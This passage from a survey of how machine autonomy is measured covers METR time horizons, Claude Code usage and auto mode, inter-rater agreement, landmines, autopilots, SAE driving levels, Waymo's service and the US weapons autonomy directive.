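The settings for human involvement were hard to interpret. An AutoGen agent set to "always" consult its user may still continue after a delay if the developer gave it an automatic reply. Many applications contain several agents with different settings. In both Dream Team and GraphRAG, one agent consults a person and the others do not. Under the scoring rules, both belong in the middle level, but the agreed ratings put GraphRAG in the lowest and Dream Team in the highest.

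Inspection also misses anything that appears only when the agent runs, such as how it responds to its user or how its actions change its surroundings. Developers can also add their own tools that a search for AutoGen's settings won't find. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. Their three levels don't settle this question because they don't measure how much the agent does between approvals.

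### Testing how long a task an agent can finish

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests agents on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to do it. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

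Write t for the time a task takes a human, p for the agent's chance of success, and h for its time horizon. The curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

where b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is 4 hours and b is 1. For a 4-hour task the right-hand side is 0, so p is 0.5. For an 8-hour task it is −1, which makes p about 0.27, and for a 2-hour task it is 1, which makes p about 0.73.

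METR says that the time horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work alone. According to METR, agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50 per cent success rate is an average over unlike tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

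Horizons have grown so fast that they have become hard to measure with existing tests. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 12-hour figure is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks in the set were long enough to challenge the model. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

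METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe abilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure" in the title of their account of the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A time horizon measured on coding tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would choose a research project.

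### Recording how people use agents

Usage records show how much independence people give agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the length of turns in Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then fell slightly.

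The rise in turn length was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models could already do more alone than users let them. It also accepts that turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a model that did the same work twice as fast would have turns half as long without being any less independent.

Two other measures from the same sessions give conflicting results. New users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users who had completed 750 sessions. This suggests the agent was more independent with experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, which suggests it was less independent. Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check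 each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. An assessor who counted only one kind of involvement would mistake this change in how users supervise for a change in how much they supervise.

Counting user interruptions also misses the times when the agent stops by itself. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

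Later figures give reason to doubt how much an approval means. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent submitted for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on several subscription plans. In this mode a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. User approvals will presumably fall as a result, even if the agent's ability and users' trust have not changed.

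These figures measure different things:

| Evidence | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50 per cent time horizon | About 12 hours of human work for Claude Opus 4.6 | Capability |
| Sessions without manual approval | About 20% for new users, over 40% for experienced users | Permission |
| Sessions that start with permission requests off | 25% | Permission |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% for new users, 9% for experienced users | How often the operator steps in |
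| Length of a turn | Median of about 45 seconds; one in a thousand over about 45 minutes at the January peak | A mixture of permission, capability, speed and choice of task |

The 12 hours is the time a person would need for a task, and the 45 minutes is the time the agent spent working, so the difference between them does not measure unused ability. METR's tests also involve no user who might interrupt and no real consequences.

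### Inferring autonomy from behaviour alone

Sometimes an assessor has no documents, code or usage records, as when an army encounters an unfamiliar drone. Pittman proposes comparing what such a machine does with what a person would do. The measure is

L ≡ ε(Σ Hₐ, Σ Oₐ)

where Hₐ stands for human actions taken from a prepared table, Oₐ stands for the machine's observed actions, and both sums run over the time of the observation. The sums string the actions together in order. The function ε is the edit distance, which is essentially the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. A larger distance means a higher level of autonomy.

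Suppose a person would go forward, turn left, go forward and stop, but the machine goes forward, turns left twice and stops. One substitution makes the sequences equal, so the distance is 1. Pittman assigns level 1 to scores from 0 to 1.9, level 2 to scores from 2 to 2.9, and so on up to 5.9 for level 5. The result is a minimum, since the machine may be able to do more than the observer has seen.

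Pittman presents the measure as a theoretical framework and reports no tests on real machines. The measure's basic weakness is that it scores how differently a machine behaves from a human. A self-driving car that drove exactly like a careful person would get the lowest score, while a remotely controlled car with an erratic driver could get a high one. The scale also has no level 0, so even a machine that a person steers throughout would reach level 1.

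The proposed algorithm keeps only those observed actions that also appear in the human table, so it ignores anything the machine does that no person in the table did, even though these actions should raise the score most. Longer observations also leave more room for differences, and Pittman gives no rule for converting a distance of 40 to a scale that ends at 5.9.

### Agreement between raters

Whatever the evidence, two people who apply the same scale to the same machines should usually get the same result. The share of machines on which they agree is a poor guide by itself, because some agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

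κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters sort 20 machines into high and low autonomy.

| | Ben says high | Ben says low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana says high | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Ana says low | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

Ana and Ben agree on 15 of the 20 machines, so observed agreement is 0.75. Ana rates half of the machines high and Ben rates 11 high. If they had sorted the machines at random in these proportions, they would both have said "high" with probability 0.5 × 0.55 and both "low" with probability 0.5 × 0.45, which adds up to 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, meaning that the raters achieved half of the possible improvement over chance agreement.

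Overall agreement among the three raters in Cihon and colleagues' study was 0.64, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which allows for more than two raters. Agreement was highest for orchestration (0.67) and human involvement (0.65), followed by environment (0.60), observability (0.47) and actions (0.30).

The low kappa for actions may understate how often the raters agreed. Eight of the ten applications ended up at the highest level for actions and two at the middle one. If the raters' individual marks had the same split, chance agreement would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean that pairs of raters agreed about 78 per cent of the time. The even split for observability gives a chance agreement of 0.5, so its kappa of 0.47 would mean agreement about 74 per cent of the time. Kappa can be low even when raters often agree if nearly all the machines belong in one category, so a more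 varied sample would be a fairer test of the raters.

Agreement among raters does not show that a score is right. Three raters who all trust the same out-of-date manual will make the same mistake.

### Stability across sites and software versions

A score should stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. To check this, an assessor can run one version of the software at two sites and then run the next version at both. If the score differs between sites, it partly reflects the site, and the assessor should publish a separate score for each because an average would not describe either one. For example, the fan-out of Olsen and Wood's planning robots depended heavily on how cluttered the maze was.

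Versions matter most for software that changes often. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says auto mode is the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. Two people with different versions could therefore leave every setting unchanged and get agents that consult them to different degrees. Similarly, the 60-second timer moved the agent roughly from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale for the questions it covered, because the agent no longer had to wait for an answer. A score for such a product needs a version number, a list of settings and a date.

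The assessor's own choices can also change a score. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of the length of task any one agent can do.

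### Whether the score predicts anything

People usually want a score to help them plan, so it has to predict something that wasn't used to calculate it. A company could score ten delivery robots on operator independence in June and count how often each one needed help in July. If the scores predict those counts no better than assuming that every robot would need the average amount of help, the company should not use them to decide how many operators to hire.

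Levels of automation did poorly on a test of this kind, since Jamieson and Skraaning found little sign that they predict an operator's performance. Time horizons have a mixed record. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates on METR's scale with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

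Naam's estimates came from converting scores on another index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But METR's own warnings would lead us to expect a large gap. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and it found that agents do worse on messier ones. A manager could reasonably use time horizons to choose between two agents for well-defined coding work, but they are a bad basis for promising that an agent will finish a 12-hour job that depends on colleagues and unwritten knowledge.

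### Recurrent errors

Many wrong scores come from rating only the advertised mode of a machine that has several. A score based only on Claude Code's manual mode, in which the user approves most actions, would be wrong for the quarter of sessions that start with permission requests off. A score based only on its most independent mode would be wrong for most of the other sessions. Assessors can avoid both errors by scoring each mode separately and reporting how often people use it.

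Assessors also overlook remote helpers. Cheon and Shin found field operators walking behind delivery robots in Seoul, and a driverless car may have staff who assist it from another building. Human help can be just as hard to see in software. Anthropic found signs of a human in the loop for 73 per cent of the individual actions it sampled from its customers' agents, but the true share may be higher because it could not see whether people checked the results later. To find helpers, an assessor can ask for staff rotas and records of communication with the machine, and watch what it does when the connection fails.

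Comparisons are unreliable when studies use one name for different things. Lassiter and Bent note that researchers may apply the word "agent" to a program that calls a tool, one that pursues a goal over many steps, or one that adapts over time. The average autonomy score for "agents" could rise from one study to the next because the second left out the simplest programs.

Treating ranks as quantities is probably the easiest mistake to make, because the results look precise. Anthropic had its model Claude rate almost a million actions for autonomy from 1 to 10 and averaged the ratings for groups of similar actions. Trading cryptocurrency averaged 7.7 and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2. These averages are a reasonable guide to which group is more autonomous, but they don't show that trading is more than twice as autonomous, because the ratings are only ranks.

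Even a real quantity, such as time, can mislead when it is used to measure something else, such as difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal increases in task length do not mean equal increases in difficulty. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

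## Classifying landmines, autopilots and self-driving cars

A landmine can lie armed for years and then explode without any help from the soldier who laid it. Ranking machines by operator independence alone would put the mine above an airliner's autopilot, which trained pilots supervise, and above a driverless taxi, which can call on remote staff. The order is different when the machines are ranked by maker independence and autonomous power.

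### The landmine: one act, one trigger, one rule

Hellström starts from Franklin and Graesser's definition of an autonomous agent, which a thermostat also meets. A landmine senses its surroundings through its trigger and explodes when something activates the trigger. The explosion destroys the mine and so affects what it will sense afterwards. On this reading, the landmine is fully autonomous.

The last step is open to doubt because the definition requires a system that acts over time, and a mine acts only once, much like the payroll program that Franklin and Graesser excluded. Hellström's defenders could reply that a mine keeps sensing for as long as it is armed, which a payroll program doesn't. Whether or not the mine meets this definition, it is completely independent of operators, because nobody has to do anything for it to work once the soldier has armed it and walked away.

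That score applies only if the assessment starts when the soldier arms the mine. Before then, a person carries the mine, chooses where to put it and sets the fuse, and the location largely determines who will step on it. The score also depends on the trigger, because an otherwise identical mine that a soldier has to set off with a switch has a human in the loop.

A landmine's makers determined almost everything about how it behaves. They chose the explosive, the trigger and the rule that connects them. They could not know who would step on the mine or when, but those facts come from the surroundings, and the mine computes nothing. Bertschinger and colleagues' information measure gives a similar result. An intact mine scores 0 bits because anyone who knows the pressure on its plate can tell whether it is about to explode, and the mine's own state adds no information.

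Hellström mentions the related objection that a mine is hardly autonomous because it explodes to serve its constructor's agenda and not its own. This is a good point about constructors, but it doesn't affect the claim about operators.

Hellström calls the mine fully autonomous but low in autonomous power. Its only action is to explode. Its only interaction with the world is sensing whether a two-state trigger is on or off, and its decision rule is to explode if and only if the trigger is on. On an illustrative scale from 0 to 4, the mine scores 1 for each of actions, interactions and decisions.

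None of these scores measures harm. Scharre notes that a mine and a toaster both use very simple mechanical switches and leave humans out of the loop once someone has activated them, but that their risks are radically different. The two would score much the same on all three measures. Hellström handles harm separately, on the lethality axis of his chart.

### Whether a mine is merely automatic

A landmine can be both "automatic" and, in Hellström's term, "fully autonomous", because the first term describes its complexity and the second describes its relation to a human controller. Many people would call a mine automatic and keep the word "autonomous" for more intelligent machines. Scharre lists mines among the "automatic" devices in that usage, but also says that humans are out of the loop.

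Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in the sense that matters to ethics or law. If so, every machine, including a driverless taxi, is automatic in the strict sense some writers use. This is a reason to distrust any sharp line between "automatic" and "autonomous". Lundgren and Wood prefer a scale from purely mechanical devices to full moral agents. A mine would sit near the mechanical end, which fits its low autonomous power.

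Lundgren and Wood also point out that the most widely accepted definition of an autonomous weapon, one that selects and engages targets without further human input, covers landmines. They take this as one sign that the definition is too broad for most debates, though they think its breadth can help in setting very basic rules.

A mine makes a crude selection, because its makers choose how much pressure the plate needs, and a plate can ignore a rabbit but respond to a person. It responds in the same way to a soldier, a farmer and a cow, however, so one could argue that the victim's own step does the selecting. How much this matters depends on why someone is classifying the weapon. If the purpose is to protect people who walk across a field after the soldiers have left, it makes sense to include mines, because the important fact is that there is no operator. Including them would be a distraction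 when writing test requirements for software that recognises targets.

### Mines that switch themselves off, communicate or move

In response to the international campaign to ban landmines, military designers developed some newer mines that destroy or disarm themselves after a set period, to reduce harm to civilians. Their rule is slightly longer than the old one: explode if the trigger is on and the period has not ended. Such a mine combines a clock reading with the trigger signal, so it scores (1, 2, 2) for autonomous power. Its operator independence is still complete because nobody has to return to switch it off, and its maker independence is still close to zero because people set the period in advance.

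Timers can fail, and if one in ten did in a field of 1,000 mines, 100 mines would still be live after the end date and would behave like ordinary mines. Lundgren and Wood want definitions to cover what a weapon does "if properly functioning", so that a fault doesn't take the weapon outside the rules. That is sensible for law, but an assessor who scores the field also needs the failure rate, because the design alone would suggest that every mine is harmless after the end date.

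In a "self-healing" minefield, the mines detect a gap in the field and move to close it. Each mine can move as well as explode, and it responds to information about its neighbours in addition to its own trigger. A simple version, in which the nearest mine moves into the gap, might score (2, 2, 2), which would put it above the timed mine however the assessor combines the numbers. Maker independence also rises a little, because the makers wrote the rule for closing gaps but did not decide which mine would move or where it would go.

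Communication can raise or lower operator independence, depending on whether the machine communicates with other machines or with people. Mines that exchange signals only with each other remain independent of people. If the army adds a radio link so that a soldier can switch the field off, the soldier is on the loop, and operator independence falls even though the mines can do more. An army might reasonably consider that an improvement. If the link fails, the field is as independent of the soldier as an ordinary minefield.

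### Aircraft autopilots

Antsaklis (2019), in *Defining Autonomy and Measuring its Levels*, dates the first aircraft autopilot to 1912. Modern autopilots hold direction, speed and height through gusts and air pockets thousands of times a day. An autopilot that holds height works much like a thermostat. It compares the measured height with the height the pilot set, moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference, and measures again.

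An autopilot has very low maker independence because its makers wrote the rule that produces its corrections, even though they did not specify each one. An adaptive controller has slightly more because it changes its own settings when the aircraft starts to respond differently. Its makers determine how the settings change, but not what they will be at a particular moment. Antsaklis rates adaptive control as more autonomous than a fixed controller because it keeps the system stable through larger changes.

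More advanced autopilots plot a route or land the aircraft. The University of Queensland researchers suggest comparing them with simpler systems either by how often the pilot has to give input or by how general each instruction is. A pilot who can tell the aircraft to fly from Melbourne to Brisbane has a more autonomous system than one who has to specify coordinates, heights and speeds.

On a hypothetical route with eight turns and four changes of height, a pilot using the simple autopilot would give it 12 instructions after take-off, while a pilot using the route-planning system might give only one. The simple autopilot holds height and heading without help between instructions, so it scores high on that function, but it scores much lower on the whole flight. It looks independent because its function is narrow, which also keeps its autonomous power low, at about (2, 2, 2). A system that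 plots a route and lands by instruments might score (3, 2, 3), because it performs more kinds of action and plans ahead but still relies on a few separate readings.

The effect of supervision on a machine's score depends on whether the assessor counts interventions or attention. During a five-minute automatic landing, the pilots might watch the instruments the whole time without touching the controls, which would count as no interventions but five minutes of attention. Olsen and Goodrich's formula measures the attention a machine needs to keep performing well, which doesn't settle how to count this supervision. If the landing would have gone just as well with nobody watching, the attention demand is zero, but the pilots watch because a fault close to the ground would leave them very little time to react.

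Landing is harder than holding a height, so an autopilot that can land has more autonomous power, but pilots are also least willing to look away during landing. The more capable autopilot can therefore have closer supervision. The Queensland researchers note that an aircraft may plan its own route on some parts of a trip and leave the riskier parts to human judgement. A single score for the whole flight would not show this difference. They accept that people could agree to call an aircraft autonomous once it can taxi, take off, navigate and land by itself, but only as shorthand for those functions.

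None of this evidence applies to Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance package for cars, despite the name's association with aviation. An aircraft at cruising height is usually far from anything it could hit, so its pilots often have time to work out what has gone wrong, while a driver in traffic may have a second or two.

### The driving task and the six SAE levels

The car industry's scale comes from *J3016* (2021), a standard published by SAE International, an association of engineers. It ranks driving systems by how much of the "dynamic driving task" they perform. The task covers steering, speed control, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling with lights or the horn. It excludes choosing the destination and departure time, so entering an address does not count as driving.

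The levels also depend on the fallback, which is what happens when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle. Either a person takes over or the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash. The conditions the system can handle are called its operational design domain, which can be very narrow. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on one military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour.

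| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial automation | System | Driver supervises | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | Driver, when the system asks | Limited |
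| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Everywhere, in all conditions |

From level 0 to level 4, the scale mostly measures operator independence. At level 2, the driver must supervise constantly. At level 3, the driver can stop watching the road but must respond to a request to take over, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At level 4, nobody has to respond. Some level 3 systems can pull over by themselves when there is a clear hard shoulder, but SAE still classifies them as level 3 because they cannot guarantee a safe stop in every situation within their domain.

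Unlike the earlier steps, the step from level 4 to level 5 widens the conditions in which the system can drive without changing how the work is divided between person and system. A driverless shuttle confined to the military base and a taxi that covers a large city can both be at level 4, although the taxi has far more to deal with. NIST's score for environmental complexity and the measure of autonomous power would both distinguish them.

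How independent a system is rated depends on which function is assessed. Automatic emergency braking can brake without waiting for the driver, so it is highly independent within that one function. SAE still places it at level 0, because it doesn't take over any part of the driving for more than a moment. Ordinary cruise control is also at level 0, because it holds a speed without responding to other traffic.

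ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a technically equivalent version of the standard, bases each level on the roles that the design gives the user and the system, not on what they do in practice. If a driver with a level 2 system reads a book for ten minutes, a log of interventions would show ten minutes of independent driving, but the system would still be level 2. The level also applies to whichever feature is running. One car might park itself at level 4 and drive on the motorway at level 2, so "a level 4 car" can be as misleading as "an autonomous aircraft".

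The same document lists "autonomous" and "self-driving" as deprecated terms. An engineer quoted in SAE Update (2022) said that the public uses "autonomous" casually and that the word had never been appropriate from an engineering point of view. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) describes concerns about whether the levels are clear and whether they can accommodate new technology.

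### Driver assistance and driverless taxis in late 2026

Most systems in private cars that control both steering and speed are level 2, including those that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is a level 2 system for use on all kinds of roads. Mercedes-Benz offered a level 3 system, but only for motorway traffic jams at up to 40 miles an hour, and dropped it in January 2026 in favour of a forthcoming level 2 system. A higher-level system is therefore not necessarily more useful. Mercedes drivers could stop watching the road, but in far fewer places than Tesla's supervised system could steer.

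Waymo's driverless taxis are at level 4. The American company provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). State data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day.

The domain is still limited, and it can shrink. In November 2026 Waymo had 13 operating areas in the United States, and its cars had been allowed onto freeways in five of them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). That month California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Sataua reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and that another had tried to get around police cars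 that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It had also paused them after similar incidents in May and gradually resumed them from late July.

The taxis stayed at level 4 throughout, because people and the system still divided the work in the same way on the streets where the taxis operated. But their domain shrank, and they handled a narrower range of situations without a driver. An assessor who reported only the level would have missed this change, which was the most important one in the service that year.

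The construction incidents also show a weakness in counting interventions. If the cars entered the closure without requesting help, a log would record them as fully independent when they most needed it. To score well, a machine must recognise the limits of its domain, and an assessor has to check this against what happened on the road.

Even a perfect safety record would not show how much people had helped a car to drive, because a remotely driven car can be safe too. Waymo's safety record is nevertheless sometimes offered as evidence of how autonomous its cars are. The company says its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make firm conclusions difficult.

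### Remote assistance and remote driving

SAE distinguishes remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, from remote assistance, in which a person gives information or advice while the system keeps driving. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed.

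A car's level can depend on whether a remote operator steers it or gives it instructions. In an interview in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), an engineer from the committee that defines the levels described a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. The car counts as level 3 if someone at the operations centre steers it past with a joystick, but as level 4 if that person sends instructions and the car carries them out.

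This distinction makes sense for safety. Joystick control depends on the video and radio links at every moment, but an assisted car can still brake by itself if the connection drops. AVSC (2023), from an industry group called the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, likewise describes cars designed to reach a minimal risk condition when they meet something beyond their abilities, after which they can ask for guidance. But the rule is a poor measure of how much help a car gets. A car that asked for a new path every kilometre could be at level 4, while one designed for a few seconds of joystick control each month would be at level 3.

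Reimer gives more weight to the people involved, including Waymo's remote staff, who can step in when a car has a problem. "It is not autonomous driving," he told Sataua. He calls it highly automated, with many human components behind the scenes. He and SAE may agree about the facts, because SAE's levels depend on who performs the driving task at each moment, while Reimer is describing everyone the service relies on.

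A rate of assistance would be more informative than either description, but ride totals do not provide one. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 20 of the 51,000 daily rides in California led to a request for help, and each request took a minute. Staff would spend 42.5 hours a day on 2,550 requests. That would keep fewer than two people busy on average, though the company would need more on duty for busy periods. If people drove the cars remotely and each ride lasted 15 minutes, the work would take 12,750 hours a day and keep about 530 people busy on average.

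Both services would have empty driver's seats, but their operator independence would be very different. To calculate operator independence for a real service, an assessor would need to know how many requests for help the cars made, how long staff spent on each, and how often a car should have asked for help but didn't.

### Why a learned driving policy leaves the level unchanged

The SAE levels don't depend on how the software was made. Suppose a company replaces the hand-written route and lane planner in its level 4 taxi with a neural network trained on recorded driving, and freezes the network before release. The taxi stays at level 4 because the system still performs the whole driving task and its own fallback on the same streets.

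A self-driving car's maker independence score rises if "specified" means that a person wrote the rule down. The engineers chose the training data and the objective, but nobody wrote an instruction to slow down beside a particular kind of parked van. If "specified" means fixed before runtime, the score stays about the same, because the company froze the network beforehand.

Two systems can also rank in opposite orders on the two measures. A level 2 system might use a learned policy for all its steering while the driver supervises constantly. A level 4 shuttle might follow a fixed loop by hand-written rules with nobody on board. The level 2 system depends more on its operator and less on its makers than the shuttle does.

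A learned policy could still affect the level indirectly. If training made a level 3 system reliable enough to always reach a safe stop by itself, its makers could redesign it to no longer need a driver as the fallback. It would then qualify for level 4 because of the new division of work, and an equally reliable hand-written program would qualify too.

### The scores side by side

The table below rates each machine in its usual mode, starting when someone activates it. The numbers in brackets are rough scores for actions, interactions and decisions. They reflect what each machine can do, so the pilots' supervision lowers an autopilot's operator independence but not its autonomous power. The simple autopilot and the self-healing minefield tie because the scale is coarse. The two taxis have the same autonomous power because they drive equally well in the same places. Hellström gives credit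 for the algorithm's complexity, so he might rate the taxi with the learned algorithm slightly higher.

| Machine | Operator independence | Maker independence | Autonomous power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary landmine | Complete once armed | Almost none: one fixed response | Very low (1, 1, 1) |
| Mine that switches itself off | Complete once armed | Almost none: people set the period in advance | Low (1, 2, 2) |
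| Self-healing minefield | Complete, unless a soldier can switch it off by radio | Low: the makers leave open which mine moves | Low (2, 2, 2) |
| Autopilot that holds height and heading | High between instructions, lower over a whole flight | Almost none: the makers wrote the correction rule | Low (2, 2, 2) |
| Autopilot that plots a route and lands | Few instructions, but close supervision during landing | Some: the makers leave the route open | Medium (3, 2, 3) |
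| Level 2 driver assistance | Low: the driver supervises constantly | Low if hand-written, higher if learned | Medium (2, 3, 2) |
| Level 4 taxi with a hand-written planner | High within its domain, with remote help on request | Some: the makers leave the route and manoeuvres open | Fairly high (3, 3, 3) |
| Level 4 taxi with a frozen learned policy | The same as the hand-written version | Higher, if "specified" means that a person wrote the rule | Fairly high (3, 3, 3) |

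## Classifying weapons for military and legal decisions

Armed forces classify weapons to find out which rules apply to them. Because a rule either applies or doesn't, most official definitions of an autonomous weapon set a threshold. Scholars more often use a scale, as Hellström did and as Lundgren and Wood recommend.

### What a reviewer has to decide

A reviewer of a proposed weapon may have to decide whether its ability to act without an operator means it needs special approval. Whether the weapon is lawful is a separate decision. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Commanders must later decide whether each attack is lawful. They may aim only at military targets, and they must take feasible precautions to limit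 harm to civilians.

The decision about special approval is the only one of these that depends directly on how a state defines autonomous weapons. Whether a weapon is lawful is a separate question from whether it acts by itself. A nerve gas shell is unlawful even if a soldier aims and fires it, and a gun that shoots down incoming rockets by itself may be lawful.

An army that used a scale to decide how weapons are approved would still need a cut-off. If it scored weapons from 0 to 100 and sent those above 60 to senior officials, reviewers would first have to agree on every component of the score, and then they would argue over weapons near 60. A test of one task, such as choosing the target, gives them less to argue about.

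A threshold does not show how far above it a weapon is, and manufacturers can design weapons to stay below it. For example, a company could add an approval button to a weapon that otherwise chooses its own targets. The weapon would stay below the threshold even if an operator pressed the button 200 times a day without looking.

### The American test

The best-known threshold, from the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is whether a weapon, once activated, can "select and engage" targets without an operator. Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack.

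A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. If an operator sees twelve tanks on a road and fires twelve missiles at them, the missiles are semi-autonomous even if they coordinate which tank each one hits. If the operator instead sends the same missiles into a valley to attack any tank of that model, the missiles select the targets and are therefore autonomous.

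The line is less clear for "fire and forget" missiles, which search for their target after launch. The Department of Defense counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the missile will detect only the selected target when its sensor switches on. A missile fired at a lone warship in open sea would meet this condition, but the same missile fired into a crowded strait might not, because it could detect a tanker first. The classification therefore depends partly on the crew's tactics and cannot be determined by inspecting the missile alone.

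An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but a human on the loop can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. It still counts as autonomous. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, or mines, even though a landmine needs no operator.

Weapons that meet the definition normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Some are exempt:

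- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or mass attacks, and that fire only at equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer might.

In an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review.

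The definition counts only the operator's interventions, but the review also covers the makers' work. Before development, the officials must verify that the logic for selecting targets accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request more input. Before the weapon enters service, its makers must show that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms can require a new review, so a weapon that kept changing its own algorithms by learning in use would be hard to approve.

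The test is the same as in 2012, although the 2023 version uses "operator" where the original used "human operator". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the latest revision to January 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered another revision within 90 days and a review every year after that. Reviewers will need to record which version they applied.

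Other orders may matter more than the definition. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* inferred from this that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the department's January AI memo "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. If that reading is right, the same weapons would still count as autonomous, but their designers would have to meet a weaker standard.

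### The Red Cross and British definitions

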